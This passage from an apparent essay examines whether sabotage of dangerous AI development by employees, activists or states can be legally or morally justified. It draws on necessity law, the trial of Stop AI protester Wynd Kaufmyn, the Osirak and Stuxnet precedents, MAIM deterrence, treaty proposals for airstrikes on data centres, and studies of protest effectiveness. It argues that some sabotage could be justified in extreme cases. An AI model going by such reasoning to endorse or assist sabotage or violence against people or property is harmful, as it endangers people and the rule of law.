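English judges reached a similar result in *R v Jones* (2006). Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, protesters had entered military sites, and some had damaged vehicles. They relied on a statute that allows reasonable force to prevent a crime, and argued that the invasion was the crime of aggression. The House of Lords agreed that aggression was a crime under international law, but held that it wasn't one under English law because Parliament had not made it one.

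Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, still had some sympathy for civil disobedience, which he said had a long and honourable history in Britain. He described a kind of bargain in which protesters behave with a sense of proportion and accept the penalty, while the police and the courts show restraint and take sincere motives into account in sentencing.

Judges don't always show such restraint. In 2026 four members of Palestine Action, a group opposed to the arms trade with Israel, stood trial over damage at a factory of the arms company Elbit Systems. The Bristol Cable (2026) reports that the judge barred them from arguing necessity or lawful excuse. The jury convicted them, and the judge found a "terrorism connection" although prosecutors had charged nobody with a terrorism offence. According to openDemocracy, the sentences ran from five years and eight months to eight years and eight months.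 The man with the longest sentence had also seriously injured a police officer, so the protest was hardly proportionate in Hoffmann's sense.

Defendants have sometimes done better in the United States. Climate activists who had interfered with an oil pipeline in Minnesota won permission to argue necessity to a jury, according to a press release from their supporters (Common Dreams, 2018). The state's supreme court had only declined to hear the prosecutors' appeal, so the activists' lawyer overstated the result by calling it a precedent from the state's highest court. The jury never ruled on the necessity defense because the judge acquitted the activists first.

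### Justification or excuse?

Legal systems also differ over what a successful plea of necessity means.

| Legal system | How it classifies necessity |
|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 3.02 | Justification |
| US federal law, as in *Schoon* | Justification |
| California | Unsettled, since judges use the language of both |
| Germany | Justification under section 34, with a separate excuse in section 35 |
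| England | Usually an excuse, as "duress of circumstances", and in rare cases a justification |

The opinion in *Hsiung* shows why it is hard to tell whether California treats necessity as an excuse or a justification. One passage calls necessity a decision not to punish somebody "despite proof of the crime", which sounds like an excuse. Another describes the conduct as justifiable and not criminal.

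In Germany the difference has practical effects. If section 34 covers the employee's act, the act isn't unlawful, so a guard has no right of self-defence against it. The German Civil Code also requires an owner to put up with damage to his property when the damage is necessary to avert a present danger of much greater harm, but lets him claim compensation. This is close to the view that a person can be justified in breaking a machine and still owe its owner something.

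Section 35 would not help her, because it excuses people who act to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them, and she is mostly trying to save strangers. English law on duress of circumstances is a little wider. It can cover people the defendant reasonably feels responsible for, but it also requires a threat of death or serious injury that leaves her no reasonable alternative to breaking the law.

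### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

In 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn, a protester against AI, put some of these questions to a court. She taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than forty years. She is an organiser of Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent international ban on developing AI because its members think it will probably cause human extinction.

The San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* gives the prosecutors' account of a protest on 22 February 2025. Members of the group chained the front doors of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and sat down in front of them. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. Kaufmyn and others refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

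The protesters had called their action civil disobedience. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that the protest took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Guido Reichstadter, one of Kaufmyn's co-defendants, claimed a right of necessity to act against an imminent threat to people's lives.

This was a fairly clear case of civil disobedience by Rawls's definition. The group acted openly, nobody reported an injury, and Kaufmyn said she was willing to go to jail. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, did accuse the protesters of endangering public safety. Chained doors can be dangerous in a fire, but the prosecutors didn't say in their statement whether anybody was inside.

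Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. The defence also wanted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to testify about the dangers of AI. A judge had quashed his subpoena in December, but the defence hoped to issue it again. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified for her.

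In June 2026 the jury convicted her on all four counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse at a riot. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, Mishaan said Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the business-interference count because of free-speech problems under the First Amendment.

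It is less certain whether Begert let the jury consider a necessity defence. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* says the jury rejected Kaufmyn's argument that her actions were necessary, which suggests he did. But neither the prosecutors' statement nor Gazetteer SF's report on the sentence mentions a jury instruction on it.

Russell's testimony doesn't settle the question, because the court could have admitted it for another reason. Trespass with intent to interfere with a business requires a specific intent. In *Hsiung*, the appeal court held that the trial judge had rightly refused an instruction on necessity, but should have let the jury hear about Hsiung's honest belief that necessity made his actions lawful. If the jury accepted that he held this belief, it might have found that he lacked the required intent. The court therefore reversed his conviction for the same kind of trespass,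 though it upheld another for refusing to leave the property. Kaufmyn's jury could have heard about her beliefs only as evidence of her intent, and rejected that evidence without deciding whether the blockade was the lesser evil.

Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, which custody credits reduced to seven, and she began serving them on 14 August. He also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said they would challenge the stay-away order. Neither Gazetteer SF nor IBTimes UK reports an appeal against the conviction.

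A full necessity defence would have been weak on the elements in California. Kaufmyn saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, which is frighteningly soon if she is right, but much later than the emergencies judges have in mind. The blockade was planned, as Hsiung's actions were. It also had almost no direct effect on the danger, because the office was closed that Saturday and its doors were chained for only part of the day.

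A seven-day sentence is mild, and perhaps close to Hoffmann's bargain. In *Hsiung* the judges quote an older opinion about trespassers at a missile plant, which held that those who defy the law must be ready to bear the consequences and hope that historians will look kindly on them. Kaufmyn had said much the same about bearing the consequences before her trial.

### Are there lawful ways to stop dangerous AI?

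A court would judge Kaufmyn's alternatives as they stood in February 2025. Five months earlier, California's governor had vetoed a bill that would have imposed stricter safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. Campaigners could fairly say they had tried legislation and lost. A judge could answer that legislation can work, because the bill had passed both houses.

By the end of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers at leading AI laboratories had signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter, as quoted by IBTimes UK, warned of a "real risk" that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It makes a protester's fear harder to call unreasonable, but it also shows that people inside the laboratories can raise the alarm in public without breaking anything.

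California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who report catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in April 2026. Like the EU's whistleblower channel, these laws give a worried employee somewhere to take her evidence. But neither requires a company to get a licence before it trains a powerful model, so the official who receives her report might have no power to stop the work. A court might also conclude that lawmakers had considered a ban and chosen disclosure instead, which would make a necessity defence harder to plead.

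Federal policy gives protesters a better argument. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that month that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

It is also hard to sue a company over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports in its headline that lawyers doubt anyone could. In US federal courts, a plaintiff normally has to show a concrete injury that affects her in particular and that has happened or is imminent. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit, the judge told lawyers that it was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial*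 (2026).

A judge may therefore decide that the danger isn't imminent enough either to let a citizen sue the company or to excuse her for blocking its door. This is unfair to her if the danger is real, but she can still campaign for a law. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher turned campaigner, is urging governments to make it a crime to create superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, Democracy Now! reports. Kaufmyn has also turned to City Hall, and told Gazetteer SF that legislators are the ones who need to stop the companies.

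The judges in *Schoon* went further and treated an appeal to Congress as an adequate alternative however unlikely it was to succeed. That is too strict, because nobody could then plead necessity against a danger that Congress might deal with, even if Congress couldn't act in time. It would be fairer to compare the lawful option's chance of success with the illegal one's. Lobbying for a law on AI may have only a small chance, but a brief blockade has no better chance unless it persuades lawmakers, and then it depends on the same legislature.

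The comparison might help an employee who knew that her managers were hiding an emergency, had reported it without getting an answer, and had only hours left to act. She could point to the prisoner in *Lovercamp*, whose earlier complaints had been futile. To rely on that case, she would also have to tell the authorities what she had done as soon as the machine was off.

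## May a state sabotage another country's dangerous technology?

A government that can lawfully close a laboratory at home has no such power abroad. Its authority at home depends on laws the owners live under, courts they can appeal to and, in a democracy, elections they can vote in. The owners of a foreign laboratory have no such relationship with that government. If French officials went to Geneva to close a laboratory, the Swiss police would be entitled to remove them, even if they carried a valid order from a Paris court.

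Still, the foreign state behind response C in the Laboratory case has one reason to act that the employee lacks. Part of its job is to protect its citizens, who might die in the catastrophe and never had a vote in the country that allows the work.

### Force between states

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. There are two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force against a threat to international peace, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Developing a dangerous technology isn't an armed attack, so a state that relies on Article 51 has to argue that it may act before an attack happens.

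The usual test for using force before an attack comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the ship, killing at least one American. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force must not be excessive. Many lawyers accept this test today, though others read Article 51 literally and think a state must wait for the attack.

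Lawyers who accept Webster's test usually distinguish pre-emption from prevention. A state pre-empts when it sinks a fleet that has sailed to attack it. It acts preventively when it burns a neighbour's shipyard because the neighbour might attack some years later. Only pre-emption can pass the test. In 2002 the US government argued that states should adapt the idea of imminence to modern weapons, but most governments have not accepted a general right to use force preventively.

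The Laboratory case is awkward for both ideas, because the researchers aren't planning to attack anybody. International law has two other doctrines that might fit better:

- **Countermeasures.** A state that has suffered an illegal act may break some of its own obligations towards the offender to make it comply. It may not use force, and it normally has to ask for compliance first. Since the laboratory's work is lawful, the foreign state would have to show that the host country had broken an international duty, perhaps the duty not to let people use its territory to harm other countries.
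- **Necessity.** A state may plead that breaking an obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". It can't use this plea to excuse aggression.

In 1997 the International Court of Justice considered Hungary's plea that necessity justified abandoning a joint dam project, which it feared would cause ecological damage. The judges said that even a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. They rejected the plea, partly because the dangers Hungary cited were uncertain. A state that sabotaged another country's technology because of a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would face the same objection.

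Everything so far assumes that the foreign state uses force, but it is unclear whether a cyber operation counts as force. A common approach compares the operation's scale and effects with those of ordinary force, so software that wrecks machinery may count, while software that switches it off for an afternoon probably doesn't. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* considers cyber sabotage of AI development and concludes that most operations would fall below the threshold for force.

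An operation below the threshold can still be illegal. States may not coerce one another in matters each is free to decide for itself, and whether to permit a line of research is normally one of them. Some governments also treat any serious interference with computers on their territory as a breach of sovereignty. According to Lawfare, the United Kingdom doesn't accept sovereignty as a separate rule and relies instead on a broad ban on intervention. A foreign state that disabled the project without breaking anything would therefore have more room to argue that it acted legally, but it wouldn't have clear permission.

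### Authority, last resort and proportionality

The just-war tradition, to which Aquinas contributed, offers a moral test that doesn't depend on the wording of the Charter. One requirement is legitimate authority, which rules out private wars. A government can meet it because it may fight on behalf of its own people, but that doesn't give it authority over another population or entitle it to regulate its neighbours' laboratories.

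Last resort requires the state to first try milder methods that have a reasonable chance of working. A foreign state has many that the employee lacks, such as showing the host government its evidence, offering to pay for safety measures, threatening sanctions or going to the Security Council. To judge proportionality, the state must weigh the value of the machine and also the risk that the other country will retaliate or that other governments will copy the sabotage. If disabling the machine is likely to start a war, the deaths in that war count against doing it.

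In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer argued that a state may strike first if its enemy shows a manifest intent to injure, is actively preparing in a way that makes the intent dangerous, and would pose a much greater risk if the state waited. He set a much higher bar, supreme emergency, for killing civilians. Under his test for striking first, unlike Webster's, a state needn't wait until the last moment. But the test is hard to apply to researchers who mean no harm. Anyone using it against a reckless laboratory must replace the intent to injure with something else, such as a refusal to stop after seeing good evidence of the danger.

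### Osirak, Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-supplied nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel said that Iraq wanted the reactor to make nuclear bombs, and that it had to attack before the reactor started up because a later attack could have spread radioactive material over the city. In effect, Israel argued that this was its last good opportunity to act, a standard some philosophers of defence prefer to requiring that a threat be strictly imminent.

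In Resolution 487, the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack as a clear violation of the Charter, affirmed Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted in favour, and its ambassador explained that Israel had failed to exhaust peaceful means. The Council imposed no sanctions.

Historians disagree about whether the raid helped. Iraq had no nuclear weapon when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and supporters of the raid give it some of the credit. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in the journal *International Security* in 2011 that Iraq's programme had been drifting before the attack and that the bombing prompted Saddam Hussein to back a larger, secret effort to build a weapon. Inspectors uncovered and dismantled that effort only after the Gulf War of 1991. The raid may have delayed an Iraqi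 bomb by closing one route to it, but then reduced that delay by making Iraq more determined to find another.

Stuxnet, malicious software that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged uranium-enrichment machines at Natanz in Iran. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. Many people argue that it was a use of force, but according to the Lieber Institute no state has said so. Governments that want to be able to use such methods themselves have an obvious reason to avoid calling it that.

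It is also unclear how much Stuxnet achieved. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, says it probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have. In 2012 the *New York Times* reported that American officials believed the wider campaign had set Iran back by eighteen months to two years. A year later the analyst Ivanka Barzashka called the evidence for any setback inconclusive, and suggested that Iran might even have benefited by learning where it was vulnerable.

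The strikes of June 2025 were much more violent. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites, commanders and scientists on 13 June, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordo and Isfahan on 22 June. The twelve-day war killed hundreds of people in Iran and more than two dozen in Israel. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. But Israel National News' *IAEA chief* reports that Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), wrote in March 2026 that there had been no evidence of Iran building a bomb. He also called Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium and its refusal to allow full access a cause for serious concern. His account gives more support to a preventive case, based on what Iran might do later, than to a claim that an Iranian attack was imminent.

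The first assessments of how far the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme conflicted. A leaked American intelligence report put the delay at a few months, the Pentagon said one to two years, and President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated". In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable", according to JNS's *IAEA* (2026). The agency could no longer say how much enriched uranium was at the damaged sites or whether Iran had stopped making it.

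The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026. The Korea Herald's *Grossi* (2026) reports the International Atomic Energy Agency's estimate that most of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan. Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it, enough for as many as ten bombs if it decided to make them. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, also said that Iran had declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the 2025 strikes began, and it did not appear to have been hit in either 2025 or 2026.

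In June 2026, the Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reported that the agency still had no information on the stockpile. The Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026) is more favourable to the attackers, reporting that Grossi told the Security Council in late October that he had no evidence Iran had repaired the damaged sites.

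So the damage has lasted longer than the leaked estimate, although we can't know how long the first campaign would have worked without the second. The attackers have destroyed a good deal of equipment, but the uranium has probably survived and inspectors can't check it. Any judgement of proportionality should include this loss of inspections, because a state that can't see a rival's programme may feel it has to bomb again based on a guess.

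### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect similar confrontations over AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, or lose control of it and endanger them all. The state's rivals couldn't rely on its promise to behave well. But they could sabotage its project, and a government that expected this would have little reason to rush ahead. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threat is to make the project fail, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on a threat to punish an attacker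 afterwards.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect capable states to threaten sabotage when a rival makes a bid for AI dominance, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome. Even if these forecasts are right, they don't show that states would be justified.

A later essay, Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), does make the moral claim. The RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. They think a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage it can be proportionate and justifiable. They also defend acting on the threat in some cases, writing that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs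 in a rival state were designing the next generation of AIs by themselves.

Rehman and his colleagues are right that the threats are coercive, in the non-moralised sense, but that doesn't settle whether the threats are wrong. Hendrycks and Khoja's answer is strongest where a government openly says it will use superintelligence to subjugate its rivals, and weaker where a company is trying to cure diseases and its rivals fear what somebody might do with the result. The original paper calls MAIM "preventive sabotage", which is accurate and puts it in the category that international law is least willing to allow. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but that example has the problems of evidence and access described above.

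A state that fears domination may also have gentler options than sabotage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses how the United States could make preventive war less likely by convincing other governments that it wouldn't use advanced AI to dominate them. The paper doesn't claim this is the best option, but a state that has never asked for such assurances, or has ignored them, can hardly call sabotage its last resort.

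### Is threatening sabotage easier to justify than doing it?

International law mostly prohibits a state from sabotaging another country's dangerous technology. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is illegal whenever using that force would be illegal. A state might avoid this rule by threatening only a cyber operation below the threshold of force, though it would still be trying to coerce another government.

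Philosophers are more divided. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez condemned nuclear deterrence because they thought it wrong to intend to do something wrong, even conditionally. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka had argued in 1978 that it may be right to form such an intention if doing so is likely to prevent the situation in which it would be carried out. Threatening to disable machines is much easier to defend than threatening to burn cities, so someone could reject nuclear deterrence and still accept threats of sabotage.

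If the sabotage would be justified, a warning is usually better than silence, because it gives the other side a chance to stop. If it wouldn't be justified, Kavka's argument holds only if the threat works nearly every time. When the threat fails, the state must either back down or commit a wrong that can no longer deter the project.

MAIM is likely to go beyond threats. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend a series of steps from mild interference to severe attacks, and write that states can use early escalations to show a rival that it has crossed a line. States following this advice would carry out some sabotage to make their larger threats believable. Each act of sabotage needs its own justification, including a reason to think it will help.

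### What deterrence would need

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. The state making the threat can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. It is believably able to carry out the threat.
5. It is believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the other side would gain.
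7. The other side responds to costs and benefits.

Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. MIRI objects that companies could approach this point gradually, with no single step that clearly justified a response. A foreign government would also struggle to tell how close they were. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats will make rivals accept inspections, but MIRI points out that this is circular if a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

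MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. In war games about AI, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but the essay's author had not seen them stop one. A delay of a few months might not deter a government that expected to dominate the world, so the threats would have to extend to things unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

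Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have left it vague which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the power grid to test them. They add that projections usually have automated research taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. A vague threat may be enough to frighten a rival, but it weakens the argument from predictable force, because a laboratory can't reliably stay within limits that nobody has defined.

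*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that large AI projects may become so well protected that covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, leaving a state that wants to keep up its threat with only missiles. The state might fire them at a data centre in the mistaken belief that a rival was training its most advanced system there, and so risk nuclear war. The paper adds that deterrence requires both sides to believe in the threat already, and that in any crisis someone may not yet understand it. It doesn't reject deterrence altogether, since a race to build AI could also lead to nuclear war and a delay might give researchers time to make AI safer.

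Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like escalation, and suggest that a rival who does so despite warnings confirms its belligerent intentions. That inference is hasty, because a company also needs strong security to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing a dangerous model. Rivals who treat every security improvement as hostile are asking the company to stay exposed to theft so that they remain able to sabotage it.

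### A treaty that provides for force

The main alternative is for states to agree on the rule first. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on advanced AI and wrote that its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In his 2026 essay, he explains that he meant states using force to protect a ban that was already working, and that conventional weapons would be enough.

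His hardest example is North Korea, which he says probably has around 50 nuclear bombs. If it built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he would have diplomats explain that other countries were terrified and would destroy the building unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts North Korea would respond to a strike with nuclear weapons, but he would support the strike despite that risk. If North Korea did respond that way, millions of people could die. His argument therefore depends on a very high estimate of the danger from AI, and an estimate of 10 per cent might not be high enough.

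*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) turns a similar idea into a draft treaty. Under its notes, airstrikes are a last resort after all diplomacy has failed, and each use of force would be reviewed to prevent abuse. *Article XII*, If Anyone Builds It's version of the article on force, cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and says that self-defence may require pre-emptive action because superintelligence would threaten everyone so quickly.

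Countries that join such a treaty accept the rule and know the penalty. They also limit their own AI projects, so it is harder to suspect them of attacking a competitor to get ahead. The minimal form of MAIM includes no such commitment, so a state could sabotage its rival and continue its own research.

But North Korea might never sign, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that hasn't consented to it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they didn't break it when they built nuclear weapons. Members also can't give themselves a right to bomb outsiders by writing one into their treaty, because the UN Charter prevails over other agreements. If they cited Article 51, they would be stating their own view of self-defence, which the outsider may reject.

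The Security Council could close this gap. Its decisions bind every member of the United Nations, including those that voted against them or had no vote, and it may authorise force once it has found a threat to peace. If the great powers were as frightened as Yudkowsky thinks they should be, they could pass a resolution authorising force. But they could also use their vetoes to protect their own AI projects, which are likely to be the most advanced.

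A state that hasn't signed a treaty still isn't morally free to endanger the rest of the world. The danger it creates is what justifies stopping it, just as it would justify stopping a man threatening people with a revolver. A treaty helps by giving the state notice and offering it the same terms as everyone else. If many governments with different interests have examined the evidence, the decision to stop it is also less likely to rest on one state's mistake or ambition.

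### Response C with and without authorisation

On the facts given, the foreign state isn't justified in disabling the project on its own. It has suffered no armed attack, the danger isn't imminent in Webster's sense, and nothing shows that it has even spoken to the host government. It has a stronger claim to act for its own citizens than the employee has to act for strangers, but it fails the test of last resort for much the same reason she does. It also has little excuse, since it has experts and diplomats and has had time to use them.

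Suppose instead that the host government has seen strong evidence of a much greater danger, refuses to discuss it and is about to allow an irreversible step. The Security Council is deadlocked, but the foreign state can stop the work for long enough to matter, without injuring anyone or making war likely.

In that case the sabotage could be morally justified even if it was illegal. An independent commission similarly called NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia illegal but legitimate. A state that carries out such sabotage should then admit what it did, publish its evidence and offer compensation, because other governments can't judge an operation that nobody acknowledges.

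With the Security Council's authorisation, disabling the project would be lawful. It would also be justified if the host had refused inspection and a negotiated closure, and if the operation was likely to reduce the danger without doing disproportionate harm. Authorisation by a group of treaty members would carry moral weight too, but it wouldn't make the act legal against a country outside the treaty. If the host government asked for help, the foreign state could switch off the machine without anyone else's permission.

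## Does sabotage by private groups achieve its end?

Anyone who justifies sabotage by its end has to show that it serves that end. If the employee in the Laboratory case breaks the machine and people are in as much danger as before, she has wrecked somebody's property for nothing. Evidence that sabotage fails would therefore defeat the ends-first defence. The means-first objection doesn't depend on results, because a critic who thinks the employee has no standing to stop the work will still think so if she succeeds.

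Private saboteurs have sometimes achieved limited aims, such as higher wages or the closure of one plant. They have had much less success in stopping an activity when other people could take it over and had strong reasons to continue it.

### If one laboratory stops, will another take over?

Yudkowsky bases much of his case against private violence on the claim that everyone in the AI industry is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, decided the work was too dangerous and tried to shut the company down, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, competitors would buy its chips. If a researcher died just before making a discovery, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

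Partial success is also worth less here than in other causes. Campaigners who prevent one coal-fired power station leave the world slightly cooler than it would have been. Yudkowsky thinks AI is different because a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere. On his view, if 5 per cent of AI research were shut down, everyone would still die, only slightly later. The delay would be less than 5 per cent, because research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers.

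He compares attacks on AI companies to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. The killing does nothing to the disease, however certain the parents are of the diagnosis. One reader doubted that attackers would recognise themselves in this comparison, since they believe their target is part of the cause. The reader suggested comparing them instead to someone who bombs nuclear power stations to end cancer, who at least has a theory, though a bad one, of how the act would help.

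AI researchers use the same argument to excuse staying in their jobs, saying that resigning wouldn't help because others would replace them. Yudkowsky thinks they are right about the facts. An activist who urges them to resign anyway can't easily claim that stopping one researcher makes no difference. But a resignation may persuade colleagues to reconsider, whereas breaking a machine gives them no new reason to do so.

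Another reader replied that delay has value. If Google's laboratory closed while it was ahead of its rivals, the world might gain months to pass laws or learn how to make AI safe. This is a good reply because Yudkowsky's argument depends on his belief that AI will almost certainly kill everyone unless governments ban it worldwide. If the risk is instead 10 per cent, a few more months of safety research might reduce it.

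The employee would gain at most the time the nearest rival needs to catch up. If the laboratory needs a year to repair the machine and its nearest rival is four months behind, the world gets the technology at most four months later, and perhaps sooner if the rival hires the idle staff. If the rival is already level, she gains no time. The delay also helps only if somebody uses it, and a third reader pointed out that political violence makes it harder to build the coalition that would do so.

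*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists many ways attacks could increase the danger. Laboratories might classify their research, cancel outside audits and stop protecting whistleblowers. The Chinese government might refuse to deal with anyone linked to the attackers, and frightened executives might rush development. The essay offers no data, and some of its predictions are more believable than others. Companies under attack would almost certainly tighten security, but guards and background checks might slow their work as well as hide it. The loss of openness is more worrying, because outsiders can't easily control a danger they can no longer inspect, as with Iran's nuclear sites after the bombing.

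A commenter objected that the essay was mostly about attacks on researchers, with little about attacks on equipment. The objection is fair, because colleagues may well treat a murdered researcher as a martyr, while destroying equipment creates no martyr.

### What the research on campaigns and protests found

Yudkowsky also writes that movements with nonviolent doctrines succeed more often, especially in states with functioning police. Several readers asked which statistics he meant. The best-known are in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference mainly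 to participation. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 active members, roughly four times as many as the average violent one.

More recent campaigns of both kinds have done worse. In a 2020 article, Chenoweth reported that since 2010 fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and only 8 per cent of violent ones had succeeded.

Critics argue that the two categories are too broad, because the violent campaigns were mostly armed insurgencies and many of the "nonviolent" ones included rioting. In *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (2018), Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley studied 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation. One of their examples is the Egyptian revolution of 2011, when crowds attacked police stations. Chenoweth and Stephan's numbers are therefore good evidence against starting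 a guerrilla war, weaker evidence against breaking things during a mass uprising, and even weaker evidence against sabotage by a handful of people who want to stop one industry in a democracy.

Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) is closer to that case because it concerns how voters in a democracy react. He studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. To estimate the effect of violence, he used rainfall in April 1968, after the assassination of Martin Luther King. Rain kept people off the streets for reasons unrelated to local politics, so he could compare otherwise similar places. He concluded that violent protests moved 1.5 to 7.9 per cent of white voters towards the Republicans, probably enough to decide that year's election.

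The method works only if April's rain affected November's votes in no other way, and Jonathan Mellon has catalogued nearly 200 ways weather might influence what people do. Voters also don't always react this way. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that local support for spending on public schools rose after the Los Angeles riot of 1992, in which more than 50 people died. They think the riot brought more Black and white voters to the polls. So riots can move voters in either direction, and someone planning a single act of sabotage can't assume it will help.

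### Can radicals help moderates?

Malm hopes that a radical wing will strengthen the rest of the climate movement. Social scientists call this a radical flank effect, and experiments give the idea some support.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff showed people accounts of more and less extreme protests. Across six experiments, tactics such as vandalism and blocking roads made people identify less with the protesters and support their movement less. Two years later, Feinberg and Willer published a study with Brent Simpson that seems to point the other way. In two experiments with 2,772 participants, on animal rights and on climate, people supported the same moderate group more if they had also read about a radical group that used tactics such as destroying property, because the moderate group looked more reasonable by comparison.

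The two findings are compatible. Someone can warm to people who write letters because they dislike people who smash windows. A British survey found something similar outside the laboratory. In November 2022 the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues questioned 1,415 people before and after, and reported in 2024 that those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate organisation. The protesters were blocking a road, so the survey did not measure how people respond to property damage.

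The comparison helps moderates only if the public sees moderates and saboteurs as separate groups. People often don't, and Yudkowsky gives a reason why perhaps they shouldn't. If a movement's leaders could gain from attacks they publicly condemned, they would have a motive to encourage attacks in private. A society that punishes the whole movement removes that motive, though it will sometimes punish innocent people for what a stranger did.

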